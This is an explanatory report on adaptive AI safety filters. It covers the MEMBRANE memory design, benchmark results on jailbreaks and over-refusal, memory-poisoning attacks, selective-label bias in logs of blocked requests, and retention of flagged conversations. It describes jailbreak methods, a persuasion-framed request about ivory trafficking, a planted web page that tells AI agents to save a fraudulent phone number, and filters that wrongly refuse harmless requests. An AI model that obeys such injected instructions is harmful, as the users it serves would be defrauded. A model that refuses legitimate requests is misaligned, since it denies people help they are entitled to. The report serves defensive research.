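An entry in the filter's memory affects only requests similar enough for the filter to retrieve it, whereas retraining can change how the filter treats any request. But harmless requests can also resemble an attack, so the filter may retrieve the entry for them too.

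### Why a list of attacks isn't enough

Suppose the memory's only entry describes an attack that tells AI systems to save a new support number. The filter checks an airline's own page, which announces that its support number has changed. The lookup returns the entry because both texts are about a new support number. This gives the filter a reason to block the page, and the memory has no entry that supports allowing it.

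Choi and colleagues measured this problem while developing MEMBRANE, a safety memory that pairs attacks with similar harmless requests. They started with a filter that had no memory and added parts of their design one at a time. The benchmarks were HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests to chatbots, and AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents. The table gives percentages averaged over several types of attack.

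| What the memory contains | HarmBench: attacks let through | HarmBench: harmless requests refused | AgentHarm: attacks let through | AgentHarm: harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.8 | 4.3 | 36.2 | 14.3 |
| Past requests with the filter's verdicts | 42.4 | 1.9 | 30.3 | 12.7 |
| General descriptions of attacks | 15.5 | 13.7 | 18.7 | 27.3 |
| Descriptions of attacks paired with harmless requests | 13.2 | 3.7 | 22.3 | 13.2 |

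Storing past requests word for word didn't cause over-refusal, but it stopped few attacks. Storing general descriptions stopped many more attacks but also matched many more harmless requests. Pairing each entry with a harmless request removed nearly all of the extra refusals. Giving each entry a field for harmless exceptions made little difference when the researchers didn't supply a harmless request to fill it from.

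*SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a memory that pairs each prohibition with an exemption. In AgentHarm tests using the model Qwen2.5-7B, removing the exemptions raised the system's refusals of harmless tasks from 9.1% to 25.0%, but raised its refusals of harmful tasks only from 89.2% to 94.3%.

Exemptions may not be enough to prevent refusals of harmless requests as a memory grows. When Liu and colleagues fed attacks into a simplified version of their system, it best balanced refusing harmful tasks with allowing harmless ones after 1,000 attacks. Another 500 raised refusals of harmful tasks from 88.6% to 89.2%, but also raised refusals of harmless ones from 8.0% to 14.2%.

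### How MEMBRANE writes and uses an entry

MEMBRANE learns from a harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it. The filter judges both, and then the system updates its memory:

1. It records whether the filter was right, let the harmful request through, or refused the harmless one.
2. A language model called the planner reads this result along with the most similar existing entries. It chooses to create an entry, update one, delete one that misled the filter, or skip the pair because the memory already covers it.
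3. If the planner chose to create or update an entry, a second model, the writer, drafts it. The harmful request supplies the conditions for blocking, and the harmless one supplies the conditions for allowing.
4. A rule-based program checks the draft. It rejects entries with missing fields, near-copies of existing entries, and new entries once the memory holds 200.

The planner can create an entry even when the filter judged both requests correctly, so blocked attacks feed this memory too. The experiments don't measure the value of those entries separately from the value of entries based on missed attacks.

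One entry came from a request about ivory. The attacker claimed to be researching the illegal wildlife trade and asked where and how traffickers in South Africa sell ivory undetected. The filter accepted the explanation and let the request through. The paired harmless request asked where people can legally watch and photograph elephants. In plain words, the entry reads:

- Technique: persuasion, by presenting the request as academic research.
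- Harm: practical knowledge that supports a non-violent crime.
- Block if the request uses persuasive framing to ask for working details of an illegal activity.
- Evidence required: the framing appears together with a question about methods of illegal distribution.
- Allow requests for the best places in South Africa to view and photograph elephants legally.

The writer files entries by technique instead of topic, so this entry might also help against someone who claims to be a researcher and asks how to sell stolen credit cards. The condition for allowing a request is much narrower and almost copies the one harmless request. It doesn't cover a journalist who asks how ivory smuggling works, although the filter is far more likely to block the journalist by mistake than someone planning a safari.

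When a new request arrives, the filter uses the memory as follows:

1. The software finds the 15 entries closest in meaning to the request.
2. A language model labels each entry "applies", "maybe" or "does not apply", and the software normally discards those that don't apply.
3. The filter reads the request with the remaining entries and decides whether to block it. The assistant receives only the requests that pass.

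MEMBRANE checks users' requests, so the travel company would have to adapt it to inspect web pages. With an entry for the fraudster's page, the filter could block hidden instructions for an AI system to remember a phone number, but allow a visible announcement of a new number on an airline's own site.

### Results on known attacks

The researchers built one memory from 80 harmful HarmBench requests and another from 32 AgentHarm tasks, each with a harmless counterpart. They stopped the memories from changing and tested them on 320 other HarmBench requests and 176 other AgentHarm tasks. They used six automated methods to disguise the harmful ones.

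To combine the two kinds of error, the researchers used a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × B × A / (B + A)

B is the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks, and A is the share of harmless requests that it allows. (F1 more often refers to a formula based on precision, which depends on how common attacks are in the test. This version doesn't.)

For example, MEMBRANE let through 42.8% of the AgentHarm tasks disguised by a method called AutoDAN-Turbo and refused 8.0% of the harmless tasks. B is therefore 0.572 and A is 0.920, which gives

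F1 = 2 × 0.572 × 0.920 / (0.572 + 0.920) = 0.705

or 70.5%. A filter that blocked everything would score zero, because A would be zero.

The next table compares MEMBRANE on AgentHarm with AGrail, another filter with a memory that grows during use. All figures are percentages.

| How the attack disguises the task | MEMBRANE: attacks let through | MEMBRANE: harmless tasks refused | AGrail: attacks let through | AGrail: harmless tasks refused |
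|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 44.3 | 7.4 | 50.0 | 31.3 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 53.2 | 14.0 | 55.7 | 29.0 |
| Branching search for a wording that works (TAP) | 26.3 | 8.9 | 39.8 | 27.8 |
| Hiding it in a task such as completing code (ReNeLLM) | 11.9 | 9.7 | 34.1 | 31.8 |
| Reversing letters or words (FlipAttack) | 0.9 | 12.3 | 26.7 | 32.4 |
| Reusing strategies that worked before (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 42.8 | 8.0 | 47.2 | 30.7 |

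MEMBRANE had the highest F1 of all the filters tested, for every attack on both benchmarks. On AgentHarm it refused 7–14% of harmless tasks, compared with 28–53% for AGrail and GuardAgent, the other adaptive memories. But GuardAgent missed fewer attacks than MEMBRANE for four of the six attack types. F1 gives equal weight to missed attacks and refusals of harmless tasks, but a company whose agent could do serious damage might prefer GuardAgent despite its refusals.

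The low refusal rate on AgentHarm also depended on the model, which was Qwen3-8B. When Choi and colleagues used the larger Qwen3-32B, MEMBRANE refused 35–48% of the harmless tasks, although the model without the filter refused none. They didn't rerun the other filters with that model, so it isn't clear whether MEMBRANE would still have an advantage over them.

The harmless requests for HarmBench were fairly easy to recognise as harmless. A language model wrote them, and three of the researchers checked a sample of 100. By majority vote they judged none of the sample harmful, but they also rated how harmful the requests looked at an average of only 1.2 out of 5.

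Two outside collections, XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, provide a harder test because they include harmless requests that look harmful. On XSTest, the filter wrongly refused 16.0% of harmless requests without the memory and 9.1% with it. On OR-Bench-Hard, the memory lowered the rate from 56.9% to 33.5%. The filter still blocked about 90% of XSTest's harmful requests. So the pairs help with difficult cases too, but the filter still refused a third of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard.

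### Learning a new attack during use

In another experiment, the memory kept learning as requests arrived. For each of the six attacks, the researchers built a small memory from the other five, then sent a stream of requests disguised with the omitted attack, mixed with an equal number of harmless requests. The filter judged each request before the memory could learn from it. The researchers ran one stream per attack on each of two benchmarks, twelve in all.

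By the end, F1 was clearly higher in 11 of the 12 streams than with the same memory left unchanged. The largest gain was for persuasion on AgentHarm, from 41.0% to 73.2%. There, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, but refusals of harmless tasks rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. Refusals of harmless tasks rose in 11 of the 12 streams, so pairing limited over-refusal but did not prevent it.

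The researchers also trained a filter's weights on the pairs used to build the small HarmBench memories. On attacks left out of its training, this filter missed 0.9% on average, compared with 12.7% for the memory at the end of its streams. But the filter refused 17.5–20.4% of harmless requests, while the memory refused 3.6–5.4%. On OR-Bench-Hard, the filter refused 94.1%.

Training a filter on harmless counterparts therefore doesn't always prevent over-refusal. Such counterparts worked much better when Xue and colleagues trained assistants, perhaps because theirs came directly from the harmful requests and resembled them more closely. The comparison isn't quite even, because the trained filter didn't learn from the streams.

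### Attackers who want the filter to refuse

An attacker could try to make a safety memory let attacks through or refuse harmless requests. Choi and colleagues tested both on HarmBench, each time starting with a memory built from 80 clean pairs.

An attacker could falsify the feedback that MEMBRANE learned from, for example by presenting harmless requests as harmful, or could write entries directly into the memory, bypassing the planner, the writer and the checks. The table shows the results at a poisoning rate of 20%. Its two columns come from separate tests with different baselines before poisoning.

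| Attacker's method | Harmless requests refused, when that was the aim | Attacks let through, when that was the aim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| False feedback | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| Entries written directly into the memory | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| Entries written directly, but given a tenth of the normal weight | 10.8% | 2.1% |

Poisoning the filter's memory barely affected how often attacks succeeded but could triple the rate of wrongful refusals. The filter treats memory entries as advice and still judges the request itself. A plainly harmful request probably still looks harmful next to a misleading entry, whereas a harmless one may start to look suspicious.

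False feedback didn't increase wrongful refusals at a poisoning rate of 10%. The filter rarely retrieved the poisoned entries, and the relevance check removed about a third of those it did retrieve.

Choi and colleagues describe the 32.1% result as a denial of service limited to certain topics, much like the one caused by the poisoned filter that blocked legal questions. For example, entries planted about one airline might make the travel agent refuse most of that airline's customers. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how many refusals a filter is really responsible for, makes the similar point that an attacker who can't get a harmful answer may still be able to make the system refuse ordinary requests.

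Reducing the weight of unvetted entries worked because it stopped the filter from retrieving them. But this protects only against entries that bypass the normal process. An entry based on false feedback goes through the planner, writer and checks, so it receives full weight. To reduce its weight, the company would have to know which feedback to distrust.

Attackers can also exploit the conditions for allowing a request. One AgentHarm entry, which came from a request to spread offensive memes, allows a request if it states that the memes are motivational and doesn't involve a fictional role or simulation. An attacker who learned this could claim that the memes were motivational. The researchers didn't test attackers who also knew the filter's instructions and wrote entries to exploit its exceptions.

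### Who supplies the harmless request and the verdict?

In these tests, every attack came with a harmless counterpart. AgentHarm includes the counterparts, and a language model wrote the ones for HarmBench in advance. Even the live streams used prepared pairs. In real use, the travel company would have the fraudster's page but no matching honest one. Choi and colleagues suggest that a language model could write the counterpart when the attack arrives, but they haven't tested this.

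Sangfor already uses language models in this way to retrain its filter's weights. Once staff confirm a new threat, the models write about 2,000 harmful examples and 2,000 harmless ones. If the threat involves a new subject, such as gambling, all the harmless examples are about that subject too. Ming and colleagues explain that if the harmless examples were about other subjects, the filter could learn to judge requests by subject alone.

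A company can also use harmless requests it already has. For each attack, SafeHarbor's software finds the three most similar stored harmless tasks, and a language model uses them to write the exemption. The examples come from a prepared collection, not live traffic. *FORK* (2026) describes a filter that uses ordinary tasks the agent completed successfully as counterexamples to overly broad rules.

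*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses past decisions to test new rules. Its rules are exact conditions, such as refusing to send confidential data to someone outside the company. When a language model proposes a change, software measures how far the change would reverse previously correct decisions, and rejects it if it would make two rules conflict. A new rule takes effect only after enough evidence supports it, and loses its effect if later feedback contradicts it. The system doesn't need a matching harmless request, but it still needs someone to label which decisions were correct.

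In MEMBRANE's live streams, a language model from a different family than the filter supplied the verdicts. It couldn't see the benchmark's labels, but replacing its verdicts with the correct ones changed the final F1 by at most 1.6 points on HarmBench. This result is encouraging, but real traffic contains more ambiguous requests than a benchmark with fixed labels.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a stricter process for real traffic. A stronger model judges each interaction without seeing the filter's decision, so that decision can't influence its judgment. Cases where the two disagree go to an independent review. So does a sample of the cases where they agree, because both models may make the same mistake.

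Some safety memories don't need to pair attacks with harmless counterparts. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, store rules only about attacks that got through. A language model first checks whether a request contains an attack technique, and if it finds none, the system ignores the memory. Hu and Hooi report that over-refusal didn't increase as the memory grew, so pairing isn't the only way to control it. But the system learns nothing from blocked attacks. The model that runs the defence also decides whether an attack succeeded, so if it fails to recognise a harmful answer, it won't write a rule.

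JailDAM, a filter for requests that combine text and images, can update without a harmless counterpart or a verdict each time. In *JailDAM*, Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o turn written safety policies into a list of unsafe concepts. They then trained a detector on how safe requests normally relate to those concepts, so it could flag requests that don't fit the pattern. During use, some requests trigger an update that replaces the least-used concept with whatever the existing concepts don't explain.

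These updates improved detection on all three collections of attacks. On one, FigStep, the score for ranking attacks above harmless requests rose from 0.84 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But nobody checks whether the request that triggers an update is harmful, so a harmless but unusual picture could enter the memory as an unsafe concept. An attacker might use a series of such pictures to push out concepts the filter needs.

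## Why do logs of blocked interactions mislead a learner?

When a filter blocks a request, the log records the request and the filter's decision, but not whether the decision was right. If a company trains its next filter or its main model on this log, it trains that model to reproduce the old filter's decisions, including its mistakes.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a customer asks the travel agent how to bring a chef's knife home from a cooking course, and the filter blocks the question. The right answer was to pack the knife in checked luggage, but the customer never gets that answer, so nothing later reveals the mistake. If the filter had let an attack through, someone could at least find the harmful answer.

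Logs of blocked interactions are an example of selective labels, where the true outcome is seen only for cases that were let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates this with bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them.

Let X be what the decision-maker knows about a case, Y the true outcome, and O = 1 if anyone observes that outcome. The learner is meant to estimate P(Y | X), but its data only allow an estimate of P(Y | X, O = 1). *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that these are different quantities. For example, a model trained on released defendants estimates how people behave given that a judge decided to release them.

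A lender's records of approved loans can make applicants look much safer than they are. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a company that made small loans in Spain. The company had approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have rejected. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it had approved in the usual way. In a simulation, the researchers also tested a scoring model on applicants whom earlier versions had accepted. Only 1.4% of the loans it favoured seemed to go bad, but the figure was 21% on a representative sample.

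Blocked requests are easier to label than rejected loan applications, because a person who reads a blocked request can often tell whether it was harmless, while nobody can tell from an application whether the applicant would have repaid. But a lender eventually finds out about every default, whereas attacks that a safety filter misses are harder to find, since an attacker who gets a harmful answer has no reason to report it.

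### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, introduced a mathematical model of learning from this kind of feedback. A learner sees apples one at a time and either bites each one or throws it away. It finds out whether an apple was good only if it bites. Each of the T rounds goes as follows:

1. An item xₜ arrives.
2. The learner predicts ŷₜ = 1 and bites, or predicts ŷₜ = 0 and throws the apple away.
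3. If it bites, it sees the true label yₜ, which is 1 for a good apple and 0 for a rotten one. Otherwise it sees nothing.
4. It has made a mistake if ŷₜ differs from yₜ, whether or not it finds out.

When a filter lets a request through, it is like the learner biting an apple. A missed attack is a rotten apple that the learner bites, and a wrongful block is a good apple that it throws away. The learner never finds out about a wrongful block, even under the model's optimistic assumption that it finds out about every missed attack.

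*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) uses an example to show why this matters. Suppose there are many types of request and exactly one is harmful. A learner that lets everything through makes one mistake, sees the harm, and blocks that type from then on. Now suppose exactly one type is harmless. A learner that blocks everything gets no evidence about which type it is, and can search for it only by letting attacks through.

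In *Apple Tasting* (2000), Helmbold, Littlestone and Long showed how much the missing feedback can cost. Take an ordinary learner that sees every true label, and suppose it would miss at most M₁ attacks and make at most M₂ wrongful blocks. Suppose also that one of the rules it could learn is always right. A version of this learner that gets only apple-tasting feedback can then keep its expected number of mistakes to at most

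M₁ + 2√(T × M₂)

This also bounds the learner's regret, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best rule, because the best rule makes none.

The second term comes from a trade-off. The learner lets through a random fraction q of the requests it would otherwise block, which releases at most qT attacks. But it repeats each wrongful block it needs to discover about 1/q times before a release reveals the error, which adds about M₂/q mistakes. The sum qT + M₂/q is smallest when q = √(M₂/T), where it equals 2√(T × M₂).

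With 10,000 requests, M₁ = 10 and M₂ = 4, the ordinary learner makes at most 14 mistakes. The apple taster releases 2% of the requests it would have blocked, and its mistake bound is 10 + 2√40,000 = 410. With a million requests, that bound rises to 4,010 but falls from 4.1% to 0.4% of the traffic. Raman and colleagues proved that when no rule is perfect, regret still grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests.

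This method lets a learner overcome one-sided feedback by deliberately releasing up to 200 attacks in the first 10,000 requests. That may be acceptable for junk mail but not for requests for help with a weapon, so a company needs ways to find wrongful blocks without releasing what it blocked.

### One million requests

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1% are attacks. Its filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else.

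| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 19,400 | 980,600 | 1,000,000 |

The filter classifies 99% of requests correctly, but 51% of the requests it blocks are harmless, because harmless requests are far more common than attacks.

The company now wants to train a new filter on this traffic. The next table compares three simple ways to do it. For the second and third, we assume that reviewers have labelled every remaining request correctly, so the errors come only from the choice of data.

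| Training data | Number of requests | Share labelled "attack" | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with blocks labelled "attack" and the rest "harmless" | 1,000,000 | 1.9% | 9,900 harmless requests count as attacks, and 500 attacks count as harmless |
| Only requests that got through | 980,600 | 0.05% | 95% of the attacks are missing |
| All blocks and an equal number of allowed requests | 38,800 | 24.5% | Attacks look about 25 times as common as they are |

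In the first case, only about 1% of the labels are wrong, but the errors are not random. They make up more than half of the "attack" labels, and they fall on the harmless requests that the old filter already flagged as suspicious. A new filter that learned these labels perfectly would make exactly the same mistakes as the old one. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) tested random errors and found that a small safety filter lost less than one point of accuracy, on a 100-point scale, for every 10% of its training labels that were corrupted. Sculley and Cormack found a similar difference in spam filtering, where their remedies worked for random errors in users' feedback but much less well for the errors that people really make.

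Dropping all the blocked interactions removes the wrong labels, but also most of what the filter needs to learn. The 500 remaining attacks are the ones the old filter couldn't recognise, so a filter trained on them might miss the obvious ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested a comparable situation with data from a child-protection hotline, where staff find out what happens to a family only if they decide to investigate. The researchers altered the data so that staff were always right when they declined to investigate. A model trained only on the investigated cases did poorly on the cases staff had confidently ruled out, and tests on the investigated cases didn't reveal the problem.

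The third option balances the sample by including every blocked request but only about one in 50 of the allowed ones. Suppose that 100 blocked requests mention a passport number, and 90 of them are attacks. Another 5,050 requests that mention one are allowed, and all are harmless. Attacks therefore make up 90 of the 5,150 requests that mention a passport number, or 1.7%. In the balanced sample, they make up about 45%, because it contains all 100 blocked requests but only about 100 of the allowed ones. A filter trained on this sample could start blocking customers for mentioning their passports. To correct this, each allowed request in the sample should count about 50 times (980,600 / 19,400).

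### How a filter confirms its own mistakes

Testing the new filter on the old log can hide all this. Suppose the new filter is perfect, blocking all 10,000 attacks and nothing else. If the test treats the old filter's blocks as the true attacks, the perfect filter appears to miss 9,900 of 19,400 attacks, while a copy of the old filter would get a perfect score. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for judging a new system come from the system it is supposed to improve on.

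Self-training, in which a filter learns from its own labels, worked well for Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector. But if such a filter wrongly blocks questions about knives in luggage, it adds them to its training data as attacks. The retrained filter then rates questions about knives as more likely to be attacks, and it may start blocking questions about razors or knitting needles, which also become training examples.

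Lenders have tried similar methods, using a model trained on accepted applicants to guess which rejected ones would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues warn that the model's errors can spread through these guesses. Their version labels a rejected applicant only when the model's prediction passes a confidence threshold, and it uses different models for labelling and final scoring. In simulation, this recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to selective labels.

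A filter can also go wrong without labelling its own blocks. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give a deliberately simple example. Translated to a filter, 90% of requests come from group A and 10% from group B, and all of them are harmless. The filter has one adjustable number, θ, which can't be negative. It estimates the probability that a request is harmless as

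1 / (1 + e^θ) for group A, and 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) for group B

and lets a request through if the estimate is at least 50%. If the filter could see every outcome, the best setting would be θ = 0, which lets everyone through.

Suppose the filter starts at θ = 0.1 instead. Its estimates are 47.5% for group A and 52.5% for group B, so it blocks all of group A. The company then retrains it on the requests that got through. These are all harmless and from group B, so training raises θ to its limit. If that limit is 5, the estimates become 0.7% for group A and 99.3% for group B. After one round of retraining, the filter rates 90% of the traffic as almost certainly harmful, although none of it is.

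A real filter has far more than one adjustable number, so its confidence about group B could rise without its confidence about group A falling. It would still receive no new evidence about group A.

An unlucky first sample can have the same effect as a bad starting point. Suppose a new type of request is harmless 95% of the time, and the company allows a type only if at least nine of the first ten examples were harmless. There is about a 9% chance that two or more of the ten will be attacks. If that happens, the company blocks the whole type and sees no further outcomes, so its estimate never changes.

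*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out when a learner should accept this risk. If present results count more than future ones, the best policy can be to stop letting cases through permanently after enough bad outcomes. If the goal is the best average result over an unlimited future, the learner should always keep some chance of letting a case through.

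### When attackers and users react

The filter also changes the traffic. Attackers reword their requests, and customers either avoid whatever triggered a block or leave. This causes distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it later receives.

Suppose that a month later, half of the wrongly blocked customers have given up. Wrongful blocks fall from 9,900 to 4,950, and total blocks fall from 19,400 to 14,450. Or suppose the customers stay, but half of the attackers whom the filter used to catch have found wordings that get through. The filter now catches 4,750 attacks, misses 5,250, and blocks 14,650 requests in total. In both cases, blocks fall by about a quarter, and an analyst who saw only the total might wrongly conclude that attackers had lost interest.

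In the first case, even an accurate count of the errors would mislead. The filter hasn't changed, and the share of blocks that are wrong falls from 51% to 34% only because customers stopped asking.

Valdrighi and colleagues study systems whose decisions change people's behaviour. A loan applicant, for example, may adjust an application to get it approved without becoming more likely to repay, much as an attacker rewords a request without changing its purpose. Earlier research showed that repeated retraining on the latest data can settle on a stable model if people react mildly enough. That result assumes the learner receives every outcome, and Valdrighi and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail when the learner receives outcomes only for the cases it accepted.

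### Reading a random sample

The most direct remedy is for people to read some of the blocked requests. If reviewers judge 400 of the 19,400 blocks, chosen at random, they should find about 204 harmless ones, or 51%. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true figure, is

√(0.51 × 0.49 / 400) = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. About 95% of such samples would give a figure within five points of the truth. A log of 19 million blocks would need no more than 400 readings for the same precision, but halving the error would take 1,600.

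Without an audit, the company can only work out a range for the attack rate. *Hidden Tails* (2026) studies the range of possible risks that remains when some outcomes are missing. In the example, even if the company knew about all 500 missed attacks, it could not tell how many of its 19,400 blocks were attacks, so the true rate could be anything from 0.05% to 2%. The audit narrows this to about 1%, give or take 0.05 percentage points.

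Random audits are much less useful for finding missed attacks. Only about one in 2,000 allowed requests is an attack, so a sample of 400 would probably contain none. Reviewers would do better to read more of the requests that the filter nearly blocked.

Reviewers could choose which blocked requests to check by focusing on those the system is least sure about. Sculley's *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) studied spam filters whose users never check the messages marked as spam. It found that the standard apple-tasting method asked for more labels than it needed, and that methods focused on the cases the filter was least sure about could do significantly better. Grant and Leslie's *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) applies apple tasting to problems such as card fraud, where "tasting" means investigating a suspicious payment. Its method repeatedly draws a random fraud model that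 is plausible given the data so far, and acts as if that model were true. The draws disagree most about unfamiliar payments, so the method investigates some of them even when the average estimate suggests they are fine.

Reviewers who work from a stored log also benefit from being able to choose the order in which they read it. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) proved in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* that, for some problems, the number of mistakes made by a learner with this freedom grows only logarithmically with the number of cases.

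A company can't estimate how many blocks are wrong directly from a sample of uncertain cases, because the filter is probably wrong more often about those cases than about the rest. It could keep a small random sample for measurement and choose the other requests for training.

Reviewers make mistakes too. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a safety classifier, reports that for many of the classifier's apparent errors, the benchmark's label was debatable or wrong. In *Protect* (2025), a second model changed about 21% of the labels in a training set, mostly by clearing items wrongly marked as failures. Reading more requests doesn't remove this kind of error. If 5% of a filter's blocks were wrong and reviewers misjudged 10% of the blocked requests, they would report that 14% of the blocks were wrong.

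Doctors have a similar problem when a treatment decision means nobody will ever see whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates models on these patients separately, using experts' guesses about the unseen outcomes, and uses the usual measures for patients whose outcome is certain. A company could likewise report clear and disputed blocks separately.

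### Unseen answers, random releases and appeals

Some requests are hard to judge without knowing how the model would have responded. The company can generate an answer to a blocked request and show it to a reviewer or a judging model without sending it to the user. If the answer to the knife question is advice about checked luggage, the block was probably wrong. For the fraudster's page, the company could run a copy of the travel agent with an empty memory and check whether it saves the false number. If a fallback model has already answered the blocked request, its answer gives similar evidence.

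An answer the user never sees shows what the model would have written, but not what the user would have done with it. An answer that looks harmless may be one piece of a larger attack. The unseen answer also shows only how the current model responds, and a request may be harmful even if that model refuses it.

For low-risk categories, a company could release a small random share of what it would normally block. The payments company Stripe uses machine learning to block transactions that look fraudulent, so it can't observe whether the blocked ones really were. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* explains how adding randomness to such decisions lets a company evaluate its current model correctly and collect unbiased training data for the next one. It also lets through some fraud that the company could have stopped.

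Appeals take less work because users identify the mistakes themselves, but the users who appeal aren't a random sample of those blocked. Suppose 5% of 9,900 wrongly blocked users appeal, and 1% of 9,500 blocked attackers do. The company receives 495 justified appeals and 95 unjustified ones, so 84% of the appeals are justified although only 51% of the blocks were wrong. If attackers learn that appeals succeed, they will appeal more often. Sculley and Cormack found that mistaken or malicious feedback from users could break some of the best spam filters of the time. An appeal is therefore a good reason for someone to read the request, but it isn't enough evidence to label the block a mistake.

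### Weighting, and where it fails

When a company knows how likely it was to check each request, it can correct for having checked some types more than others. Inverse-probability weighting counts each checked request 1/p times, where p is the probability that someone would check it. The estimated attack rate is

(1/N) × Σ oᵢyᵢ / pᵢ

N is the number of requests, oᵢ is 1 if someone checked request i and 0 otherwise, and yᵢ is 1 if it was an attack.

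This weighting corrects the balanced sample. The company checked every block, so p = 1 and each block counts once. It checked 19,400 of the 980,600 allowed requests, so p is about 0.02 and each checked request counts 50.5 times. The sample contains 9,500 blocked attacks and about 10 that got through. The weighted total is 9,500 + 10 × 50.5, or about 10,000, which gives the correct rate of 1%. The same weights correct the share of attacks among requests that mention a passport number from 45% to 1.7%. The weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because one more or one fewer missed attack in the sample changes the estimated total by about 50.

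If the company learns outcomes only for requests that got through, weighting doesn't correct the estimate. A filter with a fixed threshold never releases what it blocks, so p = 1 for every allowed request and p = 0 for every blocked one. The allowed requests keep a weight of 1, and the blocked ones would need a weight of 1/0, which is undefined. The sum therefore includes only the 500 missed attacks, and the estimated rate is 0.05%, twenty times too low.

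De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this situation is common with selective labels. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Weighting the released defendants can't show what the ineligible ones would have done if released. A very small probability also causes trouble, because a single request with a p of one in 10,000 counts 10,000 times and can dominate the estimate.

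The second requirement for weighting is that the chance of checking a case depends only on recorded information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs both conditions to get exact estimates. Kozodoi and colleagues describe how the second can fail when a lender's staff reject someone because of a court judgment that isn't in the scoring model's data. It would also fail if a company's reviewers skipped requests in languages they couldn't read and the log didn't record the language.

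For cases that are never released, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' decisions as labels if the experts almost always agree. This assumes that a conclusion shared by many knowledgeable people is probably right. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a single filter. A filter with a fixed threshold always gives the same verdict on the same request, so its consistency is no evidence that it is correct. Agreement between several reviewers who hadn't seen the filter's verdict would be better evidence.

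*The Selective Labels Problem* instead uses differences between judges. Some judges release more defendants than others, so the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges give information about people whom stricter judges would have detained. A company with a single filter may have similar information in logs from a period when its threshold was looser, or from another product with a more permissive filter.

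Audits avoid the problem of zero probability because a reviewer can read a request without releasing it to the model. A request for help with a weapon can have no chance of reaching the model and still have a 2% chance of reaching a reviewer, in which case its weight is 50. If the company has deleted the text, the probability really is zero, and the company has to make assumptions about what it can't see. Valdrighi and colleagues train their model against the worst case within an assumed range for each unseen outcome, and narrow the range using similar cases that the system accepted in the past. In their lending experiments, the results came close to those from training with every outcome visible. If a filter has always blocked a type of request, there are no such cases to narrow the range.

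## What do AI companies do with refused and flagged conversations?

Reviewers can audit blocked requests only if the company has kept them. Companies also have to decide whether staff may read what they keep, whether to train safety filters on it, and whether to train the main model on it.

Published terms mostly deal with flagged conversations, not refused ones. A flag is a mark an automated system puts on a conversation that may break the company's rules. A request for help with a weapon would probably be both refused and flagged. But an assistant might answer a novelist's question about poisons even though the system flags it, or refuse to look up another passenger's hotel without the system flagging the request.

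Anthropic's page on consumer data, *How long do you store my data?*, has a rule for flagged conversations but none for refused ones. A refused conversation that isn't flagged therefore seems to fall under the ordinary rules, and Anthropic may train Claude on it if the user allows training.

### How long companies keep consumers' conversations

The same page gives these limits for people who use Claude on a personal account:

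| Data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| A conversation the user deletes | Up to 30 days |
| A conversation the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, in de-identified form |
| Feedback, such as a thumbs-down, and related data | 5 years |
| A flagged conversation | Up to 2 years |
| The safety classifiers' scores for a flagged conversation | Up to 7 years |

Anthropic reserves the right to keep conversations "as necessary to combat violations" of its usage policy, so a user who deletes a flagged conversation can't be sure it will be gone after 30 days.

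Anthropic can keep the scores five years longer than the text. It would then still have a record that a classifier rated the conversation as harmful. A score reveals less than the text does, but without the text, nobody could check the rating or correct a mistake.

If a user gives a wrongful refusal a thumbs-down, Anthropic may store the whole conversation with the rating and can use it to improve its models, even if the user has opted out of training. People who report a bad refusal therefore give up some control over the conversation.

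OpenAI's terms are less specific. Its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) covers the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI normally removes deleted conversations within 30 days, but it may keep data longer if it bans the content or account for breaking its rules. The policy sets no limit in years but lists factors OpenAI considers, such as the data's sensitivity and the harm unauthorised use could cause.

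### When opting out of training doesn't apply

Anthropic used to train on consumers' conversations only if the consumers opted in. In 2025 it switched to training on them unless consumers opt out. Both policies had an exception for flagged conversations. Wheeler (2025) noted the exception in the new policy in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*.

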